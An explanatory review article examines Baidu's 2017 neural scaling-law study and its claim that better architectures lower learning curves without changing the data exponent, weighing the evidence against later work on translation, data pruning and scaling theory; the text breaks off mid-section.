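# Baidu's 2017 scaling study and its claim that better architectures do not change the scaling exponent

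## What the Baidu team asked and how it measured learning curves

Neural scaling laws are formulas that relate a neural network's error to the resources used to train it, chiefly the amount of data, network size and computation. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, reported an early and unusually broad set of measurements. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of data. In all four areas, error fell as a power of the amount of data. More surprisingly, they reported that better network designs lowered the curve of error against data but did not make it steeper.

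The paper appeared in December 2017 under nine names, all from Baidu Research. Joel Hestness, the lead author, was a systems researcher at the company's Silicon Valley AI Lab, according to an O'Reilly speaker biography. Deep learning at the time advanced through new designs, more data and more computing power. New designs are hard to schedule because, as Hestness and colleagues wrote, they often depend on "unreliable epiphany". In announcing the study, Baidu Research said it wanted more reliable ways to improve accuracy alongside the search for designs. The team was interested in planning questions, such as whether a company could predict, before paying for the recordings, how far doubling its transcribed speech would lower the error rate.

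A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is the number of parameters. The network learns from a collection of examples called the training set. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and the optimiser is the procedure that changes the parameters in many small steps to lower the loss. The architecture is the network's design, as distinct from its size, data and training settings.

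Four architectures matter for what follows. The LSTM (long short-term memory) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, with gates that control what the memory keeps. *Recurrent Highway Networks* (Zilly, Srivastava and colleagues, 2016) introduced the recurrent highway network, an extension of the LSTM that has several layers of processing between one item and the next instead of one. The residual network, or ResNet, is an image-processing design with connections that let a signal bypass most of its blocks of layers. The transformer relates the items of a sequence to one another directly instead of reading them one at a time. It came out only months before the Baidu paper, and the team did not test it.

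A learning curve plots error on unseen data against training set size, with a newly trained model at each point. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, warn that many practitioners also use the term for a plot of error over the course of a single training run. The Baidu claim concerns only the first kind of curve.

### The formula and where it applies

The power law at the centre of the paper is

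error = αm^(−β)

where m is the number of training examples. The exponent β sets how fast error falls as data grows. The multiplier α is the constant factor. (Hestness and colleagues fold the minus sign into the exponent, so they write −0.066 where this formula has β = 0.066.) Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log error = log α − β log m

which is the equation of a straight line. With both axes logarithmic, β is the steepness of the downward slope and α sets the height of the line. Changing α moves the whole line up or down and leaves the slope alone. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−β), whether the doubling is from a thousand examples to two thousand or from a billion to two billion.

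β is a data exponent because the horizontal axis here is the amount of training data. Many later studies instead put the number of arithmetic operations used in training on that axis, which makes the slope a compute exponent. The two exponents can differ for the same architecture.

Hestness and colleagues sketch a real learning curve in three regions. In the small-data region, at the far left, the model can do no better than guess. Their image classifiers, which had to choose among 1,000 kinds of object, stayed close to the 99.9% error of random guessing until the training set held roughly 25 images per kind. The next region is the power-law region, where the curve is straight. At the far right, the curve should flatten towards the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited data and model size because some inputs are ambiguous and some labels are wrong. The team never reached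 this last region on a real task and confirmed it only on toy problems.

### What earlier theorists expected

Power-law learning curves were not new in 2017. The exponents were the surprise, since most earlier theory gave 0.5 or 1.

The paper illustrates the theoretical value with a coin. A learner estimates the chance of heads as the share of heads in m flips. To find the average error for a fair coin, Hestness and colleagues list all 2^m possible sequences of flips, group those with the same number of heads, and add up the gaps between estimate and truth. Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving approximately 1/√(2πm), a power law with exponent 0.5. The average error is about 0.04 after 100 flips, 0.02 after 400, and 0.01 after 1,600.

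The exponent depends on how the error is scored and on other assumptions. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, points out that a loss that behaves like the square of the gap near its minimum gives an exponent of 1 for the same coin, because the square of 1/√m is 1/m. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, derived an exponent of 1 for noiseless examples with a single correct setting of the parameters, 2 when a whole region of settings is correct, and 1/2 for a deterministic learner given noisy answers. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, gives the exponent in the standard guarantees of statistical learning theory as 1/2 in general and 1 when the class of available models contains a perfect one.

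Hestness and colleagues measured exponents that mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35. At an exponent of 0.5, halving the error takes four times the data. At 0.35 it takes about seven times the data, and at 0.07 about 20,000 times.

Hutter explains why the coin example cannot account for these smaller exponents. The coin has one unknown, and any model with a fixed, finite set of parameters ends up with an exponent of 0.5 or 1 once it has far more data than parameters. He conjectures that exponents below 0.5 require data of unbounded complexity, where there is always more to learn. Theory did allow small exponents for a learner that assumes only that the function it seeks is smooth. Novikov gives the exponent for this case as 2s/(2s + d), where s measures the smoothness and d is the number of input dimensions. With s = 1 and d = 20 it is 0.09, which would be in line with Baidu's figures. But it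 is unclear what d should be. Each of the team's images contained about 150,000 numbers, and using that as d gives an exponent near zero, while the measured one was around 0.3. So in 2017 researchers had to measure the exponent.

### Building a learning curve

For each task, the team picked an architecture that held, or had recently held, the best published results on a large dataset. The dataset had to be large enough that a subset a hundred or a thousand times smaller would still allow a meaningful comparison of models. The team first reproduced the published result. They then shuffled the training data, so that any portion would resemble the whole, and split it into subsets that roughly doubled in size (0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on) across two to three orders of magnitude. They scored every model on the same validation set, which shared no examples with the subsets.

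Next they removed regularisation, meaning techniques such as weight decay (penalising large parameter values) that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. They wanted to measure how much capacity each subset required, and regularisation obscures this by reducing a network's effective capacity. They made exceptions, as in the translation results, which come from models with dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), though the team reports similar exponents without it.

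The search for model size was the most demanding part. On the smallest subset, the team tried many versions of the architecture, varying the number and width of the layers, and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. For each larger subset, they used the previous best model to estimate a range of plausible sizes, trained models in that range, and again kept the best. In most cases they also searched over optimiser settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment step), and sometimes they repeated runs from different random starting points. The learning curve made from the best model size found at each training-set size may be called the best-fit curve.

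The experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time. The longest single runs lasted six weeks, and the team often ran out of GPU memory on the largest subsets. The points there tended to drift above the line. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to harder optimisation and exhausted capacity, and further tuning closed a good part of the gap for the language models. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means that "the best model found" depends on how hard the team looked, and someone who expects a straight line has a reason to keep looking when a point falls off it.

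### Why the choice of curve matters

The translation experiment shows how much using the best-fit curve matters. The team trained LSTM networks with an attention layer to translate German into English, using 4.5 million sentence pairs. They scored the networks by the share of output tokens (words or pieces of words) that were wrong.

They began close to the conditions of the theory, with models of fixed size. A model that cannot grow will at some point run out of capacity, so they added a constant to the formula:

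error = αm^(−β) + γ

Here γ is the error at which that particular model stops improving. It is higher than the irreducible loss because a bigger model could still do better. The fitted exponent was 0.360 for a network of 17 million parameters and 0.300 for one of 48 million, and both formulas matched the measurements to within 0.6%. The team then let the model size vary, took the best model at each training-set size, and got an exponent of about 0.128.

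The exponents 0.360 and 0.128 come from the same task, data and type of network, but they differ by a factor of nearly three because they measure different things. The 0.360 describes how quickly the error of a 17-million-parameter model approaches that model's own limit, and about seven times the data halves the remaining gap. The 0.128 describes total error when the model may grow with the data, and halving that error takes about 225 times the data. A company planning its next dataset cares about the second figure, and the paper's claim about architectures relies almost entirely on curves of that kind.

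Some of the difference may come from the formula, since the team described its best-fit curves by a power law with no constant. If the true curve has a constant floor, its slope on logarithmic axes at any point is the true exponent, β, multiplied by the share of the error above the floor. Where half of the error is floor, a straight line drawn at that point has half the true exponent. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two in practice. Baidu's exponents are therefore best read as slopes over the measured range. Two architectures with the same slope over that range and the same floor would still be alike in the way the claim requires.

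Adding a constant to every fit would not have settled the matter, because a flexible formula can fit the same points in several ways. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) built an artificial dataset on which two scaling formulas both came within 1% of the best possible fit. When extrapolated to 300 times the measured range, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed 75-fold. Viering and Loog make a more basic complaint, that the Baidu team tried no alternative to the power law and did not analyse the goodness of fit. The criticism about goodness of fit is a little harsh on the fixed-size translation curves, which do come with an error figure.

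### A shift against a slope

Suppose, then, that the exponents are right. What does it mean for a better architecture to change α and leave β alone?

The exponent determines how quickly error falls as the amount of data grows. For the word-level language models it was 0.0656, so doubling the data cuts the error by about 4.4%, and halving the error takes roughly 39,000 times the data. For image classification it was 0.309, so doubling the data cuts the error by about 19%, and halving the error takes 9.4 times the data.

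The team found an exponent of about 0.094 for language models that predict one character at a time. If an improvement lowered the whole line by 5% at that exponent, getting the same benefit from data alone would take (1/0.95)^(1/0.094), or about 1.7, times as much data. That multiple is the same whether one starts with a million examples or a trillion. It is larger where the line is flatter, so the same 5% equals about 2.2 times the data at an exponent of 0.0656 and only 1.2 times at 0.309.

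The benefit of an improvement in slope, by contrast, grows with the amount of data. Suppose a new architecture starts with the same error as the old one but has an exponent of 0.104 instead of 0.094. After the data has grown about 170-fold, the new architecture has caught up with the 5% shift. After the data has grown a millionfold, its error is 13% lower than the old architecture's, and the gap is still widening. For a laboratory that expects to scale up a great deal, even a tiny gain in the exponent can matter more than a respectable gain in the constant factor.

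The same arithmetic applies when the horizontal axis is compute. The compute multiplier is how many times more compute one architecture needs than another to reach the same loss. If two architectures have the same exponent and the same irreducible loss, the multiplier is the same at every scale. If their exponents differ, the multiplier changes with scale, so a comparison at one size is a poor guide to the multiplier at another.

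Hestness and colleagues reasoned that if learning curves are parallel, researchers can test new architectures on small datasets and scale up the best one, provided the small datasets are already in the power-law region. This would be risky elsewhere in machine learning. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees, two older and much simpler classifiers, in which the learning curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Logistic regression, the simpler method, did better on small samples and the trees on large ones.

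## What the experiments compared and how far they support the claim

The Baidu networks' learning curves seemed much more consistent with one another than those of the older classifiers. On every task where the team measured two or more kinds of model, the curves were almost parallel.

For word-level language modelling, Hestness and colleagues trained three networks to predict the next word in the Billion Word Dataset, a standard collection of English text. Two were LSTMs, one with two layers and one with four. The third was a recurrent highway network with five layers of processing between one word and the next. They limited the vocabulary to the 10,000 most common words and trained on subsets ranging from 0.1% to 40% of the text, a 400-fold range. They scored the networks by cross-entropy, a loss that is low when a network gives a high probability to the word that actually follows. The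 scaling exponents of all three networks were within 1% of 0.0656.

The two speech models differed more. Deep Speech 2, an earlier Baidu system, predicts a letter or a blank for each short slice of sound and treats these predictions as independent. The other model uses attention to pick out the relevant part of the recording for each letter, and bases each prediction partly on the letters it has already produced. The two models also used different training losses. The training set held 11,940 hours of transcribed recordings. Both models had an exponent of 0.299, to within 0.7%, when scored by the share of characters they got wrong.

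For character-level language modelling, the team kept the architecture and changed the optimiser. They trained recurrent highway networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one learning rate for all parameters, and with Adam, which adapts the step size to each parameter. The exponent was 0.0936 with SGD and 0.0954 with Adam, and Adam's loss was about 5% lower throughout.

| Domain | Models | Error measure | Exponent |
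|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 2-layer LSTM, 4-layer LSTM, recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy | 0.0656 ± 1% |
| Characters | Recurrent highway network, with SGD or Adam | Cross-entropy | 0.0936 (SGD), 0.0954 (Adam) |
| Speech | Deep Speech 2, attention model | Share of characters wrong | 0.299 ± 0.7% |
| Images | Residual networks | Top-1 error, top-5 error, cross-entropy | 0.309, 0.488, 0.350 |
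| Translation | LSTM with attention | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 |

These results support the claim. The exponents for word language modeling and speech recognition differ more than fourfold, while those for different models on the same task agree to about 1%. The word experiment was also sensitive enough to detect a small difference between models. If one network's exponent had been 10% larger than the others, its loss would have fallen by an extra 4% or so over the 400-fold range of dataset sizes, and the team was reporting gaps of 1.5%.

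### Counting the architecture comparisons

The team compared architectures only in word-level language modelling and speech recognition, and every network in those comparisons used recurrent layers, which process a sequence one step at a time, as in the LSTM. For translation and image classification, the team tested one family of architecture each, and the character-level experiment compared optimisers.

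The image experiment produced only one curve, for a single family of models, so it was a narrower test than it may appear. The team started from five standard residual networks and varied their depth, from 10 to 200 layers, and their width, which gave them models of 89,000 to 121 million parameters. They treated these variations as changes of size and kept the best model at each training-set size. With the word models, however, they treated depth as a difference of architecture. If depth counts as size there too, the word experiment compares only two architectures, the LSTM and the highway network.

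The claim is that *better* architectures lower the curve without making it steeper. Yet the 4-layer LSTM was about 1.5% worse than the 2-layer one, and the paper says the highway network had "nearly identical learning curves" to the LSTMs. For speech, the paper reports equal relative gains from more data but does not quantify the gap between the two models. The only clear improvement it quantifies is the 5% from Adam, which is an optimizer, not an architecture. Comparing two designs can test whether slope depends on design even if neither is better. But researchers adopt new architectures because they work noticeably better, and the word experiment included no such change.

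The reported exponents are also less consistent than the table suggests. Hestness and colleagues list the highway network's word exponent as 0.070 in an appendix summary, about 7% above the 0.0656 in the main text and well outside the stated 1%, and they do not explain the discrepancy. The plotted curves do little to settle it, because a difference of 0.004 in the exponent changes the loss by only about 2.4% over the whole range, so "nearly identical" would be a fair description in either case. The appendix gives 0.296 for the attention speech model, while *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) lists 0.291 for an attention speech model, even though it takes its exponents from the original study. These differences are small, but they make margins of 1% and 0.7% look too tight.

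### The missing floor

Leaving out the irreducible loss, as the team did for its best-fit curves, makes exponents look smaller, because extra data lowers only the part of the loss above the floor. With L for the loss and E for its irreducible part,

apparent exponent = β × (L − E)/L

If half the loss is irreducible, a true exponent of 0.13 looks like 0.065, which is about what the team measured for words.

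The 2019 follow-up allows a rough guess at how much of the loss was irreducible. Hestness and colleagues compared the best losses at the time with targets chosen to lie near estimates of the entropy of English, the unpredictability that no model can remove. For words, the best loss was 3.37 nats (a unit of cross-entropy) and the target was 2.48. For characters, the best loss was 1.30 bits and the target was 0.70. If the targets were the true floors, about 74% of the word loss and 54% of the character loss would be irreducible, and the true exponents would be around 0.25 and 0.20 respectively.

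The word-level estimate of 2.48 nats for the irreducible loss is probably too high. Irreducible loss bends the curve on logarithmic axes, and this much would make the middle of the curve sag 5% or more below a straight line drawn between its ends, which would be hard to miss. The text is also easier to predict than ordinary English because its vocabulary is limited to 10,000 words, with one symbol standing for all the rarer ones. A smaller irreducible loss could go unnoticed. If the true exponent were 0.13 and half the loss at the largest subset were irreducible, the sag would be under 2% and the curve would easily pass for straight.

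Fits to other data suggest that the effect is substantial. For Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, Barkeshli and colleagues fitted loss against model size with and without the constant. Leaving it out nearly halved the exponent and made the mean squared error of the fit almost ten times larger. They also refitted data from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of transformer language models, with a constant, and most data exponents were between 0.3 and 0.6. Those curves are for models of fixed size, and such curves were steeper in Baidu's translation experiment too, so the constant accounts for only part of the difference from 0.066. Viering and Loog cite another study that fitted error rates with a constant and found exponents of 0.3 and 0.7.

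The LSTM and the highway network have nearly equal losses, so a shared loss floor makes both exponents look smaller by nearly the same factor. If the apparent exponents match, the true ones do too, so the floor does little to weaken this comparison as evidence for the claim about architectures.

The result is different when one model is clearly better. If the character models' loss lines were exactly parallel, with Adam's 5% below SGD's, and half of SGD's loss on the largest subset were irreducible, Adam's reducible loss would be about 7% lower than SGD's on the smallest subset and 10% lower on the largest. Adam's reducible loss would therefore fall faster, and its true exponent would be larger. So when two such models share a substantial floor, parallel lines for total loss are evidence that their exponents differ once the floor is subtracted. The Baidu data are not enough to determine which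 description is right, because the team never reached the region where the floor would be visible.

### Tuning towards the line

A floor would also explain why the points for the largest subsets drifted above the line. The drift began at 10% of the dataset for the word models and at 2% for the character models. Larger batches (more examples per adjustment to the model) and higher learning rates usually removed much of the gap.

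Each point is the measured loss of a network the team trained, so the extra tuning did not create false results. But points already on the line did not get this tuning, which might have lowered their losses too. In the example above, with a true exponent of 0.13, a line through the first half of the range would pass about 4% below the last point. A team that expected a power law without a floor would attribute this gap to poor tuning and keep tuning, but might have stopped there if it had expected a floor. An architecture with a slightly smaller exponent would produce the same drift, and the team would respond with the same extra tuning.

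Small errors in the loss matter because the word models' exponents are so small. Over a 400-fold range, a 1% error in the loss at one end changes the slope of a line between the two ends by about 0.0017, or 2.5% of the exponent. Matching exponents to within 1% therefore requires losses accurate to about 0.4%. The team reports that its tuned word models settled "at or just above" the trend, so their losses may be off by about that much.

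Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much searching over training settings a scaling law can require. They trained transformers of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen settings. With 4 combinations of settings at each scale, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was clear but forecast poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. They also found that small models are more sensitive to their settings: the share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Baidu had most of its trouble with large models. The difference matters for the exponent, because badly tuned small models make the line too steep and badly tuned large ones make it too flat.

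Tuning affects the speech comparison most directly. Deep Speech 2's error drifted above its fitted line on the larger datasets, while large attention models were easier to optimise. Hestness and colleagues treated the drift as an optimisation problem and reported equal exponents. They may be right about the best network each design could yield. But as trained, the attention model gained more from the last few doublings of data, and an engineer might reasonably count ease of training as part of what makes an architecture good.

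### Which error the exponent describes

The image experiment gave three exponents for one family of networks on one set of images: 0.309 for top-1 error, 0.488 for top-5 error and 0.350 for cross-entropy. Top-1 error counts a prediction as wrong if the network's first choice is wrong, while top-5 error counts it as wrong only if the right label is missing from the network's five best guesses. Halving the top-5 error takes about 4.1 times the data, compared with 9.4 times for top-1.

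The exponent thus depends on both the task and the error measure, which complicates comparison between domains. The exponent of 0.066 for word models is for cross-entropy, while the 0.309 for image models is for top-1 error. Using cross-entropy for both widens the gap, because the image exponent rises to 0.350. Even then the comparison is imperfect, since the lowest achievable cross-entropy probably differs considerably between predicting one of 10,000 words and one of 1,000 kinds of object. The exponents for translation and speech are for other error measures again.

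The team used the same measure for every architecture within a domain, so the mismatch does not invalidate those comparisons. It does limit them, because the reported match for both the word models and the speech models is on a single measure. Two speech models that improve equally in character accuracy might not improve equally in word accuracy.

### Firm and cautious versions of the claim

Hestness and colleagues state their result with varying confidence. In the conclusion, they write that changes of architecture and optimiser "only shift the learning curves but do not affect the power-law exponent". In the abstract, they write a little more cautiously that improvements "do not appear to affect" it. In the discussion, under the heading "Beating the Power-law", they write that architecture improvements such as depth lower the curve but "might not improve the power-law exponent", and that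 they have yet to find anything that does. Depth is an odd example, since the deeper LSTM did worse. The 2019 follow-up describes the exponent as dependent on the structure of the task, "possibly including the data distribution and model architecture".

A handful of recurrent networks had similar slopes over a few hundredfold increase in training data. This is good reason to suspect that the scaling exponent depends more on the task than on the architecture, but only weak evidence that no architecture could change it.

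The team suggested techniques that might improve the exponent, but did not test whether any of them did. For error to fall faster as data grows, a model must learn more from each additional example, and the team thought this might be difficult without changing the data itself. They proposed that later researchers measure learning curves with data filtering, augmentation (adding altered copies of examples), and generative adversarial networks, which can produce artificial examples. They also listed few-shot learning, in which a model learns a new task from very few examples, and experience replay, which reuses stored examples. A better exponent would make a large difference for language, where exponents are below 0.1, far from the 0.5 or 1 of classical theory.

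### Choosing architectures on small datasets

If the curves are parallel, the architecture that does best on a small dataset should keep the same relative advantage on a large one. Hestness and colleagues thought this could help both researchers and automated architecture searches.

The method requires the small dataset to lie in the power-law region, which is hard to check. The team found that a poor choice of optimiser settings or starting parameters could leave a model no better than random guessing, even on a dataset large enough for the model to learn from with better choices. A promising architecture could fail the small test for that reason alone. The team left a method for choosing a safe dataset size to future work.

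The slopes must also be equal or nearly equal, and a smaller lead requires a closer match. Suppose two architectures have exponents 0.004 apart, like the appendix figures for the LSTM and the highway network, and the one with the smaller exponent is ahead on the small dataset. A 5% lead would last until the data had grown about 370,000-fold, but a 1.5% lead would last only until it had grown about 44-fold. So researchers can safely use small experiments to pick out large improvements even if the Baidu claim is only roughly true, but to rank close competitors they need it to be almost exactly true.

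Results on a related problem are fairly encouraging. *DataDecide* (2025) tests whether small experiments can identify the best training data for language models. Ranking the candidate datasets at one small scale cannot predict that one will overtake another at a larger scale, yet eight methods of extrapolating scaling laws were no more efficient than this ranking. However, the study compared data rather than architectures, and the trends did cross frequently, though it was difficult to tell true crossings from noise.

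The assumed floor, or irreducible loss, can also change which architecture is predicted to do better at larger scale. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Pre-norm puts them before each processing block and post-norm puts them after. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models of 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Pre-norm did better over the sizes they trained. When they fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the curves predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at some larger scale. When they required a shared irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. Both assumptions extrapolated about equally well to the 134-million-parameter models, so the check could not show which was right. Lourie and colleagues favoured pre-norm,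 which the field had already adopted, because it did better at the sizes they had measured and because post-norm was harder to tune at every stage.

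## Later evidence and theory that architecture leaves the exponent alone

Later papers cite the Baidu study mainly as an early work on scaling laws, but some also cite it for its claim about architecture. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) argue against what they call the "conventional wisdom" that architectural changes generally affect only the constants, and they cite the Baidu study as one of three sources for that view.

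Sources also differ over whether Baidu discovered scaling laws before OpenAI. In 2024, TIME credited Baidu with demonstrating the pattern in 2017 and OpenAI with coining the term in 2020. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* connects the debate to a podcast interview with Dario Amodei, a co-author of OpenAI's 2020 paper who now heads Anthropic. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalls noticing at Baidu in late 2014 that speech models improved with more data, size and training, but adds, "I didn't measure things precisely in those days". The Chinese business article *百度最狠前员工* (Huxiu, 2026) says that Gregory Diamos, later a co-author of the 2017 study, recommended hiring Amodei. Baidu published its power laws in 2017, before OpenAI's paper, which added compute.

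### The closest retest

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) came closest to repeating Baidu's test in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*. They studied neural machine translation (NMT), for which Baidu had tried only one architecture. The team, mostly at Google, measured 20 learning curves, each with 10 dataset sizes, mainly for English-to-German translation. They give the range as 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs, but the ten sizes they list start at 1 million. Their largest training set was more than a hundred times the size of Baidu's.

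The baseline was an encoder-decoder transformer, in which one stack of layers reads the source sentence and another writes the translation. The team built it in five shapes, with 2 to 28 layers on each side. They compared it with a hybrid that keeps the transformer encoder but uses an LSTM as the decoder, and with a decoder-only transformer, which handles the source and the translation as one continuous text. For a model of fixed size they used the formula

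L = α(1/D + C)^p

where L is the loss, D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, α is the constant factor and p is the data exponent. C stands for the model's limited capacity. While D is small, 1/D dominates and the loss falls as D^(−p). When D is large, the curve flattens towards αC^p. The change comes at about D = 1/C.

Most of the fitted exponents were between 0.25 and 0.3. For the three architectures, each with about 300 million parameters, the team used a single exponent of 0.285 and let α and C differ. The last two columns below are calculated from their coefficients.

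| Architecture | α | C | Curve flattens around (million pairs) | Loss with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder transformer | 1.969 | 0.057 | 18 | 0.87 |
| Transformer-LSTM hybrid | 2.011 | 0.078 | 13 | 0.97 |
| Decoder-only transformer | 1.817 | 0.11 | 9 | 0.97 |

If two architectures share an exponent p, the weaker one can make up for its larger α by training on (α1/α2)^(1/p) times as much data, at every level of loss. For the hybrid against the encoder-decoder, that factor is (2.011/1.969)^(1/0.285), or about 1.08, so about 8% more data would compensate for replacing the transformer decoder with an LSTM.

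This holds only while data is the bottleneck. By the same coefficients, an encoder-decoder trained on about 37 million pairs matches the best loss the hybrid could reach with unlimited data, so the hybrid needs more parameters to keep up beyond that point. The decoder-only model is better on small datasets, but its fitted curve crosses the encoder-decoder's at about 9 million pairs because its capacity limits it sooner. If model size stays fixed, a small experiment can therefore favor the wrong architecture even when the exponents are equal. Baidu's best-fit curves avoid this problem because the model grows with the dataset.

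### How strong the retest is

The main architecture comparison assumes one shared exponent rather than measuring three separately, and the curves still fit well. The appendix gives separate fits for the five transformer shapes, whose exponents show "minor differences". It also plots separate fits for decoder-only and hybrid models of various depths.

Bansal and colleagues also estimated how large a difference in exponent they could have missed. Repeated runs on small datasets varied in loss by up to 2%. In a simulation, noise of that size gave the exponent a standard deviation of 0.02, so the exponents of two architectures would have to differ by roughly 0.06 to be clearly distinguishable. The simulation probably overstates the noise for large datasets, where results vary less. Still, a gap of 0.02, which is too small for this test to detect, would make a difference of about 15% in loss over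 a thousandfold increase in data.

Tuning adds some uncertainty. Choosing the best dropout rate for each dataset size, instead of using the same rate for all, lowered the exponent from 0.27 to 0.23. The team had optimised its settings for a transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers and matched the other models to it as closely as possible, which may have put the hybrid at a disadvantage. But when they repeated the comparison on Chinese-to-English translation, they tried several dropout rates for both the transformer and the hybrid, and a common exponent fitted those results too.

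This is better evidence than Baidu's word experiment in one respect, because an LSTM and a transformer decoder differ more than an LSTM and a highway network do. But the hybrid still has a transformer encoder, and the team warns in a footnote that it does not know whether the finding would hold for "very different classes of architectures".

### Changing the data instead

Baidu had suggested that changing the data might improve the exponent, although changing the architecture had not. Bansal and colleagues tested several data changes on one transformer.

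They started with about 750 million noisy sentence pairs from the web and applied two filters separately. The same exponent, 0.278, fitted the raw set and both filtered sets. In the data-limited part of the curve, the raw text needed about 1.8 times as many pairs as the better-filtered text, and with enough data all three sets led to the same loss.

They also corrupted clean data by randomising 10% of the characters, deleting 15% of the words or mismatching 10% of the sentence pairs. The exponent again barely changed. Noise in the German output did much more harm than noise in the English input. It more than doubled the loss that the fit predicts for unlimited data, so extra data could not repair the damage for a model of that size.

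Back-translation did change the exponent, making it worse. In this technique, a second model translates real German sentences into English, and the main model trains on the resulting pairs. The exponent was about 0.2, compared with 0.27 for human translations, so halving the loss takes about 32 times the data instead of about 13. Larger back-translation models improved α and C but did not change the exponent. The team trained on back-translated pairs in place of human ones, so the result is little evidence about the effect of adding them to a human dataset, but it does show that artificial data can make a learning curve flatter.

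### Broader and noisier comparisons

*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) offers a wider test, with learning-curve exponents for 19 architectures on five datasets. The exponents clustered by dataset, as in the Baidu study. Differences between architectures within a dataset were smaller but statistically significant, and the fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, deviated clearly from the rest. This supports the loose version of Baidu's claim, that the task matters more than the architecture, but counts against the strict version, that architecture does not change the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found little difference in scaling among many transformer variants but different compute exponents for transformers and LSTMs.

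In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling formulas to published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and found little sign that exponents had changed as methods improved. The field moved from recurrent networks to large transformers over that period, so if better architectures regularly steepened the curve, one might expect to see it in these results.

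But this kind of fit is weak evidence. Researchers rarely published a whole curve for each architecture, so the fit has to combine isolated points from models that also differed in data, optimiser and tuning. Newer models were usually larger as well. If methods and scale improve together, a steadily falling constant factor and a slowly rising exponent produce much the same results. The two are hard to tell apart with noisy benchmark scores, so the fit could have missed a small change in the exponent.

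### If the data sets the exponent

One family of theories holds that the exponent comes from the structure of the data, which every architecture has to learn. This would explain why architecture has so little effect on the exponent.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) give a geometric version in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. An image may contain 150,000 numbers, but real images vary in a much smaller number, d, of independent ways. If D examples cover a space of d dimensions, the typical distance between neighbours shrinks as D^(−1/d). When a network interpolates between known examples, its error shrinks as some power of this distance, so its exponent is proportional to 1/d. This is one answer to the earlier question of which dimension to use in the classical formula. An architecture could still matter if it represented the same data in fewer dimensions.

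Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, instead treat knowledge as a long list of separate pieces, which a network learns in order of how often they are useful. Novikov derives an exponent from a similar picture. Suppose the k-th most common situation occurs with a probability proportional to k^(−(1+z)), so that a smaller z means a heavier tail of rare situations. After D examples, a learner has typically met the situations up to about k = D^(1/(1+z)). The probability of meeting one beyond that point is proportional to k^(−z), which gives

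error ∝ D^(−z/(1+z))

With z = 1, the exponent is 0.5. Baidu's exponent of 0.066 for words corresponds to z = 0.07, an extremely heavy tail. If all situations were equally common, the error would fall exponentially rather than as a power law.

To add architecture to this picture, suppose one network needs n examples of a situation to master it and another needs half as many. The second network then always performs as well as the first would with twice the data. Its curve is lower by a constant factor and has the same slope, as Baidu claimed. The argument depends on the advantage being equal for common and rare situations. A network whose advantage grew as situations became rarer would have a steeper curve.

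These theories explain power laws more convincingly than they predict particular exponents. For example, the value z = 0.07 above comes from the measured exponent, not from counting situations in English text. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists predicting exponents in advance as an open problem. It also describes a widely held belief that exponents depend largely on the data, and perhaps partly on the architecture and optimiser.

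A more direct test is to change the data and see whether the slope changes. Sorscher and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, studied data pruning, which ranks examples by how informative they are and discards the least useful. In a simple theoretical model, error could fall faster than any power law if the share discarded grew with the dataset. In their experiments with image classifiers, error also fell faster than a power law over part of the range. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion, in theory, that pruning can lighten the tail of the data distribution and so raise the data exponent.

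This supports Baidu's suggestion that changing the data might improve the exponent. It need not conflict with the translation result, because Bansal and colleagues filtered for clean sentences, not informative ones, and did not filter more strictly as the dataset grew.

### If the exponents are fixed

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) propose that neither the data nor the details of the architecture normally set the exponent. They argue that current language models share fixed exponents, and that changing the data or the design mostly changes the coefficients. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

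Their formula has three sources of reducible loss, the first of which is incomplete training. A language model's last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities. When the right answer is nearly certain, training must push the scores ever further apart while the training signal fades, and the loss falls as training time to the power −1/3. If the model sees each example once, training time is roughly proportional to data, so the data exponent is also 1/3.

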